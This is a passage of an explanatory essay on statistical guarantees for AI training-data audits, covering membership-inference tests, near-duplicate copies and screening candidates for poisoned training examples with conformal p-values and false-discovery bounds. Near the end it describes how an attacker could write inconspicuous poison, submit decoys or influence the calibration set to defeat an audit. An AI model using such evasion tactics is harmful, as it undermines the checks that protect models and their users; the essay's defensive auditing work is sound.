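Researchers mostly test their methods on datasets that are about half members, as in the last row. A publisher's archive may be closer to the first row, and the publisher doesn't know π.

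*A Statistical Approach for Controlled Training Data Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that the FDR is "also referred to as the false positive rate in binary classification". This is a mistake, because the false positive rate is the share of non-members that are flagged, not the share of the list that are non-members. In the first row of the table, the false positive rate is 1%, while the false discovery proportion (FDP) is 66%. The paper's formula for the FDR is correct, so the mistake doesn't affect its method, but it could lead a reader to think that a test with a 1% false positive rate produces lists that are 1% false.

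The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) at 10% would flag 149 of the 10,000 texts only if all 149 p-values were at or below 0.0015. The test above flags texts with p-values of up to 0.01, so BH would flag fewer texts, or none.

### Comparing each text with its paraphrases

The method of Hu and colleagues, called KTD, uses paraphrases as knockoffs. Its score is the size of the model's gradient for a text, which measures how strongly the text would change the model's parameters in another training step. A text from the training set should change them less than a new one. A separate language model writes ten paraphrases of each text, and the auditor computes

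W = average gradient size of the paraphrases − gradient size of the text.

A large positive W suggests the text is a member. The auditor then applies the knockoffs+ rule, which estimates the number of false flags from the number of texts with equally large negative W values. Hu and colleagues state that this rule keeps the FDR at or below the chosen level q if the W values are independent and those of non-members are distributed symmetrically around zero.

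In the poisoning experiments, the auditor's coin flips guaranteed this symmetry, but KTD depends on the paraphraser for it. If the model predicts machine-written paraphrases less well than the originals, non-members will tend to have a positive W, and the rule will flag too many of them.

Averaging ten paraphrases causes another problem, even if the paraphrases are perfect. Suppose that every non-member and every paraphrase independently has a one-in-ten chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0, where a high score suggests membership. About one non-member in ten then scores at least 5 points higher than the average of its paraphrases. The average almost never exceeds the original by that much, because at least five of the ten paraphrases would need to score 10. The rule would therefore count hardly any of these false flags. The paper's proof of symmetry does not account for this, because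 it treats the ten comparisons as independent although they all share the original's score. The argument is sound with a single paraphrase per text.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the member half of three datasets and ran KTD at q = 10%. The table shows the error rates they measured.

| Texts | GPT-2 | Pythia 1.4B | GPT-Neo 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia texts on events) | 19.7% | 23.0% | 19.3% |
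| XSum (summaries of BBC articles) | 23.8% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| BBC Real Time (BBC articles) | 10.1% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Seven of the nine figures are above 10%, three of them only slightly. Hu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that KTD controls the FDR on XSum and BBC Real Time. Since they mention no repetitions, each figure may be the FDP of a single list, and one list at 23.8% doesn't disprove an average of 10%. But a list with several hundred flags would rarely be so far above 10% if the errors were independent, as the theorem assumes.

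They blame imperfect paraphrases. This is probably the main cause, because seven of the nine figures were also above 10% when they used one paraphrase per text. When they kept only a subset of non-members whose W values were more symmetric in a further experiment, the error rates stayed much closer to their limits. They acknowledge that an auditor can't do this without already knowing which texts are non-members.

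### Training substitute models

In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead use other models to learn what non-members look like. They tested their method, MIAFdR, on image classifiers. Applying it to a large language model would take much more computation.

The auditor collects images from the same source as the audited model's training data, trains substitute models on some of them and holds the rest back. Because the auditor knows which images are members for the substitutes, they can train a classifier to recognise non-members from a model's output. This classifier then scores the substitutes' outputs on some of the held-back images, which serve as the calibration set. A tested image gets a small conformal p-value if it looks less like a non-member than nearly all the calibration images. Zhao and colleagues then adjust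 the p-values and write that this accounts for the dependence between them, but their formula is equivalent to BH.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives the usual FDR limit for BH, the chosen level α times the share of non-members among the tested images. It assumes that the calibration images and a tested non-member are exchangeable, meaning their joint distribution is the same in any order. In one experiment, α was 15% and half of the images were non-members, so the theorem's limit was 7.5%. They describe the measured FDR of 14.5% as close to the guarantee, but it is close only to α and well above the theorem's limit.

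This is probably because the calibration scores and test scores come from different models. The images may be exchangeable, but if the audited model is more confident than the substitutes on every image, all non-members get p-values that are too small. This would be a shared factor like the one that moved thousands of genes together, and it would be the same every time an auditor tested that model.

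### Comparing with texts that the model cannot have seen

PTDI, the method of Liu, Zeng and colleagues, is closest to what a publisher would use. It works with any score, including those that need only the model's output probabilities. The calibration set is text that the model can't have seen, such as unpublished documents or news published after its training cutoff. The auditor ranks each submitted text among these by score to get a conformal p-value.

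If 40% of the submitted texts are members, BH at 10% has an FDR of at most 6%, as in the example with ten candidates, so the auditor could flag more texts and still keep the FDR within 10%. To do this, PTDI estimates the share of non-members from the p-values near 1. Non-members' p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while members rarely have p-values near 1. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 texts have a p-value above 0.9. About a tenth of the non-members should be in that range, so roughly 600 of the texts are non-members. The real estimator gives more weight to p-values the closer they are to 1, and combines two such estimates to cancel most of the bias. The auditor multiplies every p-value by the estimated share, here 0.6, before applying BH, which is equivalent to running BH at 10% / 0.6, or about 17%.

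Liu, Zeng and colleagues prove that the FDR of this procedure is at most q in the limit of infinitely many submitted texts, if the calibration texts and the submitted non-members come from the same distribution. For a finite list, the FDR may exceed q somewhat when the estimate is inaccurate. Plain BH guarantees an FDR of at most q for finite lists too, but it flags fewer texts.

The control worked well in the experiments. On WikiMIA with a fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B and a target of 5%, the average FDP was 4.94% for PTDI and 13.11% for KTD. Both methods used KTD's score in this comparison, so the improvement came from replacing the knockoff rule with real unseen texts.

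PTDI found few members when the models had seen the texts only in pretraining, the first and largest round of training. On WikiMIA, across three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and three scores, it found between 0.5% and 6% of the members with a target of 10%, and between 10% and 54% with a target of 30%. KTD's detection rates were often above 90%, but Hu and colleagues had fine-tuned their models on the member texts for at least three passes, which usually leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining.

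Low detection also affects how to interpret the average FDP. With Pythia 6.9B and perplexity, plain BH at 10% found 0.21% of the 460 members, or about one per run. The calibration set had 398 texts, so no p-value could be below 1/399, and BH had to flag at least 22 of the 858 submitted texts or none. The FDR was at most 4.6%, so lists of mostly false flags must have been rare. Since the average was only about one true flag per run, more than four in five lists must have been empty. Each empty list counted as an FDP of zero, so the average FDP among the lists that named any texts could have been several times higher.

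### The average and the single list

None of the three papers bounds the FDP of a single list, but the wording in each could suggest that it does. Hu and colleagues define the FDR as an expected value, yet describe their goal as keeping "the proportion of falsely identified training samples" within a bound. Zhao and colleagues formally define the FDR as false flags divided by all flags, without an expected value, which is the definition of the FDP. Liu, Zeng and colleagues separate the two quantities, but then say they want to construct a set with "a provable proportion of true member samples".

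The papers also differ in how much they report about the spread. Hu and colleagues don't report it. Zhao and colleagues repeated their evaluation ten times and give standard deviations for accuracy, but they report the 14.5% above only as an average. Liu, Zeng and colleagues averaged the FDP over 1,000 runs and, in one experiment, plotted its standard deviation, which shrank as the calibration set grew. This is useful to auditors, who can often collect more unseen texts easily. However, all 1,000 runs used the same model and new random splits of the same dataset, so they don't show how the FDP varies between models.

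### Unseen texts from another year or subject

PTDI's guarantee requires the unseen texts to resemble the non-members among the submitted texts. The experiments met this requirement because Liu, Zeng and colleagues randomly split one set of non-members between the calibration set and the test set. A publisher with an archive from 2015 has no such set. If it uses articles from after the model's cutoff instead, it compares old articles with new ones.

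A model that was not trained on a certain article about the 2014 World Cup may still predict it well, because the training data included many other texts about that tournament. An article about last month's election contains names and events that were not in the training data. The old article then gets a smaller p-value because of its date. If the cut-off that 1% of new articles pass lets through 5% of old non-members, the test in the first example makes 495 false flags instead of 99, and 91% of its flags are false.

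Adding more calibration texts from the wrong period wouldn't correct the error, because it is systematic. It raises the FDR itself and would recur in every repetition of the audit. Differences in subject or style have the same effect, for example if the unseen texts are news reports and the submitted ones are recipes.

The usual benchmarks, WikiMIA and BBC Real Time, can't reveal this problem because they contain no old non-members, which a test based partly on date would wrongly flag. WikiMIA's members describe events from before 2017, and its non-members describe events from after 2023. BBC Real Time has members from 2017 and non-members from 2024.

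Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a large mismatch may invalidate the guarantee. They suggest weighted conformal p-values, which give more weight to calibration texts that resemble the submitted ones. An auditor would have to estimate the weights, and any error in them would carry over to the p-values. Calibrating on unpublished texts by the same authors from the same years would be safer. Choosing the calibration texts at random in advance would be best. For example, a newspaper could withhold a random 500 of its finished articles each year. Running the audit on a second set of unseen texts, suggested earlier for detecting bursts, would also reveal a mismatch if those texts come from a different period.

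### Near-duplicates

Even with well-matched texts, a test can flag an article that was never in the training set because a close copy of it was. News agencies sell the same report to many newspapers, and websites mirror each other's pages. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) measured how often this happens when such copies are present.

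Researchers took 200 articles with naturally occurring near-duplicates, and 100 without any, from CC-News, a large collection of online news. They fine-tuned the language model Pythia 2.8B 128 times, randomly including or leaving out each article. Their test compared an article's score in a new model with its scores in models trained with and without it. They set the cut-off for a 1% false positive rate, using models trained on neither the article nor its near-duplicates.

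When the training data contained a near-duplicate of an article but not the article itself, the test flagged the article 99.7% of the time. The false positive rate stayed close to its target for articles without near-duplicates. In a second experiment with Wikipedia passages and GPT-2, near-duplicates raised the false positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

Removing near-duplicates before training didn't prevent high false positive rates. Liu, Liu and colleagues deleted near-duplicates that shared at least about 80% of their five-token sequences, then retrained the models. With a cut-off set for a 5% false positive rate, the looser copies that remained raised the rate to between 92% and 99%. Paraphrases with almost no sequences in common raised the rate only to 10%, so most of the effect comes from shared wording.

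Let r be the share of non-members that have a near-duplicate in the training set. The overall false positive rate is then

(1 − r) × (rate without near-duplicates) + r × (rate with near-duplicates).

Suppose r is 5% in the example with 10,000 texts, and the rates are 1% and 99.7%. The test then flags the 50 members, about 94 ordinary non-members and 494 non-members with near-duplicates. If the audit claims that these exact texts were in the training set, 92% of the list is false. If it claims that each text or a close copy of it was there, 94 of the 638 flags, or 15%, are false.

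The wider claim also suits the calibration set better. Texts from after the cutoff have no near-duplicates in the training data, so they are a fair comparison for submitted texts that also have none, but a poor one for non-members with a close copy in the training data.

Near-duplicates also make errors come in groups. If 40 newspapers ran the same agency report and the training set contains one of the 40 versions, the test will probably flag the other 39 too, which adds 39 false flags at once if the claim is about exact texts. Bates and colleagues showed that BH works with conformal p-values despite the dependence that comes from sharing a calibration set, but their result doesn't cover dependence between the submitted texts. Auditors can reduce this problem by grouping near-duplicates before the test and counting each group as one candidate.

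A language model retains some information about the exact text it was trained on. When every article had a near-duplicate in the training data, a randomly chosen CC-News article that was itself in the training data scored higher about 75% of the time than one that was not, compared with 50% for guessing. To use this information, an auditor needs to know the near-duplicates. In a test with eight per article, an auditor who knew of only one had a false positive rate of 70% instead of the intended 5%. The rate was 19% for an auditor who knew of two and 6% for one who knew of four. A stricter cut-off that allowed for unknown near-duplicates lowered the rate to 5%, but it no longer detected any training articles without near-duplicates.

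Liu, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor who can't rule out near-duplicates report only that the model was trained on the text or something close to it. This seems right, though their language models were all fine-tuned on the articles. A text that appeared once in pretraining may be much harder to detect, and so may its near-duplicates.

### What the list can say in court

Liu, Zeng and colleagues propose PTDI for copyright litigation. An FDR guarantee, which concerns an average over many lists, is weak evidence in a lawsuit because the defendant has to answer one list. If the court can order the company to open its training set, the list is better used to decide which texts to look up. The FDR suits this purpose because a false flag then leads only to an unnecessary search.

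In a privacy report, each flag may concern a different person. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a certain disease. Learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they probably have the disease. People just above the cut-off are usually more likely to be false flags than those at the top of the list, so an FDR of 10% doesn't mean that each person listed has a 90% chance of being in the training set. If the report names individuals, it should state that it has not established membership for any one of them.

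Membership in the training data also does not establish that a model can reproduce a text or that the text drove any particular output. The extraction experiments found that a model may be unable to reproduce a text that a test correctly recognises. A publisher who wants to show either needs a separate test, with its own null examples.

An auditor who has used plain BH, grouped the near-duplicates and found well-matched unseen texts could truthfully report: "We tested 10,000 texts and flagged 120 as being in the training set, exactly or as a close copy. If our comparison texts resemble the submitted texts that were not in the training set, the lists our method produces contain at most 10% false flags on average. This list may contain a higher share. We have not shown that the model memorised any of these texts or that they affected its outputs."

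## Outlier and drug screening: bounds that hold after the threshold or subset is chosen

Auditors often decide how many examples to flag after they have seen the scores. An auditor who runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) at 5% and gets three flags may try 10%, then 15%, and stop when the list looks long enough. BH guarantees its limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) only if the auditor chose the level in advance. Some upper bounds on the false discovery proportion (FDP) remain valid after this kind of search, and they can also remain valid if the auditor later decides to act on only part of the list, such as the examples from one contributor.

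### Raising the level until the list is long enough

Song and colleagues simulated such an analyst on DAVIS, a dataset of measured binding strengths for 30,060 pairs of a drug and a possible target in the body. They trained a small neural network on a fifth of the pairs, used another fifth for calibration and searched the remaining 60% for pairs that bind strongly. A flag was false if the pair's measured strength did not exceed a threshold for that target, which they set at the 80th percentile of the training pairs. The simulated analyst started with BH at 5% and raised the level in steps of 5 percentage points until BH selected at least 5% of the tested pairs, or about 900. Over repeated runs, the final level understated the FDP.

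This is probably because the stopping point depends on the errors. If many weak pairs happen to score highly in one data set, the list reaches 900 sooner, so the analyst stops at a lower level and prints that level beside a list with an unusually high share of false flags.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, found a similar result with a different stopping rule. Their analyst looked at every list that BH could produce and chose the one with the best balance between length and level. On records of 215 students seeking jobs and on 58,000 sensor readings, the FDP divided by the reported level averaged more than 1, although it should average at most 1 if the level is a valid FDR.

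Choosing which candidates to test can do even more damage. Périer, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence envelopes for the false discoveries with heterogeneous data*, describe an analyst who computes a million p-values, keeps the thousand smallest and runs BH on only those. The equivalent in an audit of 10,000 examples is keeping the 100 most suspicious and running BH on only those. If all 10,000 are clean, the 100 smallest p-values will be about 0.01 or less. BH at 10% compares the largest of them with 100 × 0.1/100 = 0.1, so it flags all 100.

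### Drawing a limit over every threshold

Song and colleagues replace the single level with a curve that gives, for each threshold t, an upper limit on the FDP of the list of all candidates with p-values at or below t. With a confidence the auditor chooses, such as 90%, the true FDP is below the limit at every threshold. The auditor can therefore try every threshold and keep the list that looks best.

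The method works because the joint distribution of null conformal p-values is known exactly. Each p-value depends only on a candidate's rank among the calibration scores, and if the clean examples are exchangeable, all orderings of their scores are equally likely, whatever the scoring method. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2023) describes this distribution using draws from an urn. A calibration set of 1,000 scores divides the scale into 1,001 gaps, and the urn starts with one ball for each gap. Each draw picks a ball at random, places the next clean candidate in that ball's gap, and returns the ball with another for the same gap.

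The extra balls make clean candidates cluster. If several have already landed in one gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next is more likely to land there too. This is why p-values computed from a shared calibration set have correlated errors.

The auditor can now simulate clean candidates without any data or model. For 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 candidates, the auditor draws 2,000 random numbers, treats the first 1,000 as calibration scores and computes p-values for the rest. Let F(t) be the share of these p-values at or below t. On average F(t) equals t, but in any one simulation it is above t at some values of t and below t at others.

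For each simulated curve, the auditor records how far it rises above the line at its worst point,

T = the largest value of (F(t) − t) / √(t(1 − t)) for t between 0.01 and 0.99.

The square root is there because the curve varies less near the ends than in the middle. Let c be the value of T that 90% of the simulated curves do not exceed. The envelope is then

G(t) = t + c × √(t(1 − t)),

with its value at 0.01 also used for all smaller thresholds. The real clean candidates produce one more curve of the same kind, so it stays below the envelope everywhere with a probability of at least 90%. This is exact even with few simulations. With 100 of them, the probability is between 90% and about 91%.

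To turn the envelope into a limit on the FDP, multiply it by the number of candidates m and divide by the number of flags R(t):

FDP(t) ≤ m × G(t) / R(t) for every t.

The numerator is an upper limit on how many candidates would pass if all m were clean. Some are not clean, which makes the limit more conservative.

Two refinements make these limits less cautious. The first compares lists of different lengths, since adding five flags to a list can add at most five false ones, as with knockoffs, even if the envelope allows more at the looser threshold. The second uses the number of large p-values to judge how many candidates can be clean, much as the membership test PTDI does, and takes an envelope for the largest number compatible with the data. Using both gave the tightest limits in Song and colleagues' experiments, and the second helped more when a larger share of the candidates were outliers.

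They tested the limits in two settings where they knew which flags were false. The first used artificial data with 1,000 calibration points and 1,000 candidates, of which 10% were outliers. The limit stayed above the true FDP at every threshold in 96 of 100 runs. In the second setting, drug screening, it did so in 92 of 100 runs. The target was 90, and such a count typically varies by about three in either direction by chance, so both results agree with the theory.

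In drug screening, unlike outlier detection, the calibration set includes pairs that bind strongly as well as pairs that don't. The p-value of a new pair counts the calibration pairs that bound weakly even though the network predicted a better result for them than for the new pair. Song and colleagues prove that the same envelope limits the false flags here. An auditor could use this version with a random sample of candidates already investigated and labelled as poisoned or clean.

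The bounds are conservative in both settings. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bound that holds at every threshold can be loose at any particular one, including the threshold BH would select.

### Screening for poison with 1,000 clean examples

An auditor who fixes the threshold in advance can get a tighter limit and calculate it almost by hand. Suppose an auditor wants to find poisoned examples among 1,000 candidates and has a calibration set of 1,000 other examples known to be clean. A scoring method rates how unusual each example is. Before looking at the candidates' scores, the auditor decides to flag every candidate that scores above the tenth highest calibration score. This rule flags 60 candidates.

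If all the candidates were clean, about ten would pass this cut-off on average. Ten out of 60 is 17%, and an auditor who kept raising the BH level would have reached this list at roughly that level. But the number of clean candidates that pass varies from audit to audit.

To see by how much, suppose again that all the candidates are clean, and rank all 2,000 examples from highest score to lowest. Each place is about equally likely to hold a calibration example or a candidate, like a fair coin flip. More than 18 candidates come before the tenth calibration example only if the first 28 places hold at most nine calibration examples. A fair coin gives nine or fewer heads in 28 flips about 4.4% of the time.

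The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most 18 of the 60 flags (30%) are on clean examples, but cannot claim a limit of 17%. The bound still holds when some candidates are poisoned, because they don't change the order of the clean examples. They do reduce the number of clean candidates, so the limit is slightly higher than necessary. If 950 of the 1,000 candidates were clean, the limit would be 17 flags.

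The coin flips are the same as in the knockoff experiments, with calibration examples in place of knockoffs. If the auditor flags only candidates whose scores beat every calibration score, the limit is four false flags, the same as for a list that ends at the first knockoff win.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Bates and colleagues proved that the p-values of any two clean candidates have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the calibration set. Here that is 1/1,002, which seems negligible, but each of the 1,000 candidates has 999 others to be correlated with. Compared with independent p-values, the variance of the number of clean candidates that pass is larger by a factor of

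1 + 999/1,002 ≈ 2.

If the tenth highest calibration score happens to be low, extra clean candidates pass together. The calibration set is therefore a shared factor, with a mild effect of known size. With independent p-values, the limit would be 15 instead of 18. An auditor who had 10,000 calibration examples and cut at the hundredth highest score would also expect ten clean candidates to pass, but the limit would be 16.

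A fixed cut-off can also find small groups of poisoned examples that BH usually misses. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, consider the same numbers of calibration examples and candidates, with BH at 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, so BH must flag at least ten candidates or none. If only five are poisoned, BH flags them only about 3% of the time, even with a perfect scoring method. Every non-empty list then includes at least five clean candidates, so at least half of its entries are false. Yet the FDR is only about 2%, because nearly all the lists are empty. An auditor who fixed the cut-off at the highest calibration score would always flag all five poisoned examples. If no clean candidates were flagged, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that at least one of the five flagged candidates is poisoned.

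An auditor who needs only a few possible cut-offs can name them in advance and split the 5% risk among them. With four cut-offs, each limit is allowed a 1.25% chance of failing, so all four hold at once with at least 95% confidence. The table gives the limits for the audit of 1,000 candidates, using invented list lengths.

| Flag candidates above this calibration score | Flags | Clean candidates that pass on average | Most false flags, only this cut-off named in advance | Most false flags, all four named in advance |
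|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 40 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Fifth highest | 55 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| Tenth highest | 60 | 10 | 18 | 22 |
| Twentieth highest | 80 | 20 | 31 | 36 |

Comparing lists of different lengths tightens the limits in the last column. The list of 55 has at most 14 false flags, and the list of 60 adds only five flags to it, so the list of 60 has at most 19 false flags rather than 22. An auditor who named all four cut-offs can therefore choose among lists that are at most 15%, 25%, 32% and 45% false. For the list of 60, being able to choose afterwards raises the limit only from 18 to 19.

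The bound is looser when the auditor is completely free to choose the threshold. Before the refinements, the envelope that Song and colleagues recommend would, by a rough calculation, allow about 25 false flags at the tenth highest score, or 42% of the list. An earlier envelope by Gazin and colleagues has the same width at every threshold, so it is much too wide at the small thresholds that matter in an audit. It would allow 77 false flags, more than the list contains.

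### Choosing flags by contributor

The auditor now notices that 25 of the 60 flags come from one contributor. An ordinary FDR guarantee doesn't cover these 25. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, point out that picking a subset of an FDR-controlled list can raise the FDR above its stated level. If a list of 100 has ten false flags, all ten may come from the contributor the auditor decides to accuse.

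The limit of 18 false flags also applies to the contributor's 25 flagged examples, because part of the list can't contain more false flags than the whole. So, with 95% confidence, at least seven of the 25 are poisoned. This argument gives no information about a contributor with 15 flags, since all 15 could be false. A tighter limit requires a method that uses the p-values within the chosen group.

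Goeman and Solari showed how to get a bound that holds after the list is chosen. They used closed testing, a procedure from 1976 that statisticians had mainly used to limit the chance of any false discovery. For every possible group of candidates, including single ones, the auditor tests at the 5% level whether all its members could be clean. The auditor rules this out for a group only if the test rejects it for that group and for every larger group that contains it. The auditor then finds the largest group within the chosen list that could still be entirely clean. With 95% confidence, the number of false flags in the list is no greater than the size of that group.

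All these limits hold whenever the test doesn't reject the full group of candidates that really are clean. It wrongly rejects this group at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't, it can't reject any smaller group of clean candidates either, since each lies inside the full group. The clean candidates on any list are then a group that isn't rejected, so they can't outnumber the largest such group on that list. The auditor may therefore examine the limits for every possible list before choosing one.

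For example, if four candidates have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.6, BH at 5% compares them with 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and flags the first two. For closed testing, the auditor can use the Simes test, which rejects a group if BH at 5%, applied to that group alone, would flag anything.

The test rejects every group that contains the candidate with a p-value of 0.01, since 0.01 is below even the strictest threshold of 0.0125. It does not reject the group of the other three, because their p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.6 are above their respective thresholds of 0.0167, 0.0333 and 0.05. The candidate with 0.02 would be rejected on its own, but it belongs to this group, so closed testing can't rule out that it is clean.

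| Chosen list | Most false flags, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.02 and 0.04 | 2 |
| 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 | 2 |
| All four | 3 |

One of the two candidates that BH flags at 5% may thus be false, so the limit for this list is 50%.

Closed testing can also detect effects when BH detects none. Goeman and Solari examined 16 possible side effects of a drug, with p-values from 0.02 for anaemia to 0.5 for headache. BH selects none of them. A researcher might notice that diarrhoea (p = 0.04), nausea and vomiting (p = 0.04), and stomatitis, or inflammation of the mouth (p = 0.08), all concern the digestive tract. Closed testing gives 95% confidence that the drug causes at least one of these three, even though the researcher chose the group after seeing the results. It also gives 95% confidence that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values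 are real.

This example uses Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values in a group and is powerful when many of them are moderately small. The test requires independent p-values, an assumption that Goeman and Solari say is open to dispute even for the side effects. The assumption fails for candidates that share a calibration set. Bates and colleagues showed that the test's false alarm rate, nominally 5%, then rises to 20.5% in large samples with three times as many candidates as calibration examples. Their formula gives about 12% when the two numbers are equal. They offer a correction, and Gazin and colleagues note that the Simes test is valid for conformal p-values without one.

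For 1,000 candidates, the Simes test implies with 95% confidence that, for every whole number u at once, at most u − 1 clean candidates have p-values at or below u × 0.05/1,000. Suppose the contributor's 25 flagged examples all beat every calibration score. With 1,000 calibration examples, their p-values are 1/1,001, and the bound at u = 20 allows up to 19 of them to be clean. With 10,000 calibration examples, the p-values fall to 1/10,001, and the bound at u = 2 allows only one. An auditor who plans to pick out contributors afterwards therefore benefits greatly from a larger calibration set.

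Here too, choosing a group after seeing the data weakens the guarantee. Goeman and Solari showed this with data on 22 men, using ten body measurements to predict body mass. A standard program selected four of them: waist, forearm, height and thigh. Closed testing over all ten guaranteed that at least one of the four was truly related to body mass. If the researcher had named the same four before looking at the data, the guarantee would have been at least two. An auditor who already suspects a contributor should therefore write down the name before computing the scores.

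Ten measurements form 1,023 groups, which a computer can test one by one. Goeman and Solari put the practical limit of this approach at about 20 to 30 candidates. Audits of thousands of examples need tests with shortcuts, such as the Simes test, which let a computer calculate the bounds without testing every group. *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016) applies closed testing at this scale.

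Researchers often use simultaneous bounds in brain imaging, according to Périer and colleagues. A brain scan consists of many thousands of small cubes, and researchers comparing scans test each cube for activity. They want to discuss the regions that stand out on the resulting map, and with a simultaneous bound they can say how many cubes in such a region may be false discoveries.

Périer and colleagues study data in which the null p-values have different distributions. An audit might have 1,000 calibration examples in English but only 50 in Welsh. A Welsh candidate's p-value can never be below 1/51, so no clean Welsh example can be flagged at a cut-off of 0.01. A standard bound still allows for clean flags in both languages. If half of 1,000 candidates are Welsh, it allows for about ten on average when the right number is five. The new bounds use the known distribution of each null p-value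 and were tighter in simulations. But they require the null p-values to be independent, so an auditor can't apply them directly to candidates that share a calibration set.

### Clean examples that do not resemble the calibration set

All the limits for conformal p-values assume that the clean candidates and the calibration examples are exchangeable, and a mismatch causes the same problem here as in membership tests. If the calibration set contains only English conversations and an honest contributor submits recipes in Finnish, the auditor may flag all the recipes even though nobody planted them as poison, and the limit of 18 doesn't account for these false flags.

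The scoring method can also break the assumption. Suppose the auditor scores each example by how badly the audited model predicts it. Because the model was trained on the candidates, it may predict them better than clean calibration texts it has never seen, which would make the comparison unfair even if no candidate were poisoned. To avoid this, the auditor could take the calibration examples from a trusted part of the same training set, or score everything with a separate model trained on neither group.

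Some differences between clean examples are easier to handle. In *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for values that are unusual in their context. Bicycle rentals peak at around 8:00 and 18:00, so a number that is normal at those times could be unusual at another. An auditor might similarly ask whether an answer is unusual for its question. Their p-values give more weight to calibration examples from a similar context. The guarantee covers only the FDR and assumes that each context is as common among the calibration examples as among the candidates.

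If one contributor uploads fifty near-duplicates of a harmless but odd joke, all fifty may pass the cut-off together, so the auditor should count them as one candidate, as with news articles.

An attacker who knows the scoring method can write poison that looks ordinary. The audit will miss it, but the limit on false flags still holds, because Song and colleagues allow outliers to have any scores. An attacker can do more damage to the list by submitting strange decoys that have no effect on the model. The decoys don't resemble the calibration set, so they don't count toward the limit on false flags, and they could fill the list. Anyone who can influence the calibration set could also raise its highest scores, and with them the cut-off, until the audit misses the poison.

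The 95% also covers the random draw of the calibration set, so an auditor should be careful about reusing one set. In one calibration set out of twenty, a threshold at the tenth highest score flags about 1.6% of clean examples or more, instead of the expected 1%. An auditor who reused such a set every month would get about 16 clean flags per 1,000 candidates on average, every month. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for the particular calibration set, with a confidence that the auditor chooses, but these make outliers harder to detect.

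### Whether the limits are too loose to use

Zhu and Simeone compared several ways to report the FDP of a list chosen after seeing the data. A simultaneous bound at 90% confidence was reliable in their experiments, but they call it overly conservative because it was well above the chosen list's FDP. An auditor who reports "at most 42% false" when 10% of the flags are false may discourage people from acting on a good list.

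Their alternative uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative score that averages at most 1 for a null candidate, so a large one is evidence against the null. Theirs divides a candidate's score by the average of the calibration scores and its own. If an auditor flags the k candidates with the largest e-values out of m, and the smallest of these k is E, the estimated FDP is

m / (k × E).

For 60 flags out of 1,000 with e-values of at least 100, the estimated FDP is 1,000/6,000, or 17%. The auditor may choose k after seeing the data, and the ratio of the true FDP to this estimate is still at most 1 on average. In the experiments, these estimates were closer to the truth than those of the other methods. But like the FDR, this guarantee holds only on average. Zhu and Simeone also prove that the true FDP becomes less likely to greatly exceed the estimate as the calibration set and the number of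 candidates grow, but this result gives no bound for an audit of a given size.

Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*, extend closed testing to the FDR, also with e-values. Their methods return many lists, and the FDR guarantee holds whichever one the researcher picks. On the leukaemia data, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure at 10% lists 743 genes, while their improved version lists 799 and also offers other lists to choose from. The versions of BH that they examine offer no useful choice unless BH flags every candidate. They also cite a proof that no method for bounding the FDP with a stated confidence can do better than closed testing with well-chosen tests, so better tests or better data might tighten a loose bound, but replacing closed testing with another approach would not.

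An audit can also report a limit at a lower confidence level. *Nonparametric methods controlling the median of the false discovery proportion* (2025) studies limits that hold with a probability of at least 50%. In the audit with 1,000 calibration examples, the limit at 50% confidence is nine false flags, or 15% of the list of 60. This limit is a fair summary of what to expect if the audit report states the 50% confidence level next to it.

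Most of the gap between the average of 10 false flags and the limit of 18 comes from variation in the number of false flags, not from a loose bound. If all the candidates were clean, a limit of 17 would fail about 6% of the time, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence can't go below 18. The average looks more precise only because it leaves out this variation. The limit rises further, to about 25, if auditors want to be able to choose any threshold afterwards, but they can avoid most of that increase by naming a few cut-offs beforehand.

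How useful the limit is depends mainly on how many candidates pass. With the threshold at the tenth highest calibration score, the limit is 18 false flags whether the list has 20 entries or 300. That is 6% of a list of 300, which most readers would accept, but 90% of a list of 20. A list of 20 would be unreliable even without the limit, because about ten clean candidates would pass on average.

If the assumptions hold, the limit means that at least 42 of the 60 listed examples are poisoned. This would justify removing the whole list if losing up to 18 good examples does no harm, or closing the channel that most of the flagged examples came through, but it would not justify accusing the person who wrote any one example.

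If the auditor fixed the cut-off first and chose the contributor later, the audit report could say: "We flagged 60 of 1,000 candidates as poisoned. With 95% confidence, at most 18 of these flags are false, so at least 7 of the 25 from this contributor are correct. This assumes that clean candidates resemble our 1,000 clean comparison examples and that nobody submitted decoys. We did not test whether the flagged examples changed the model's behaviour."

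## Memorised text and wrong labels: measuring the proportion by checking flags

If an auditor can find out whether a flag is correct, checking every flag gives the exact false discovery proportion (FDP) of the list, and checking a random sample gives an upper limit on it. Neither method needs p-values, knockoffs or a calibration set. Two well-known audits from around 2020, one looking for text that a language model had memorised and the other for wrong labels in test data, checked their flags.

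### Text extracted from GPT-2

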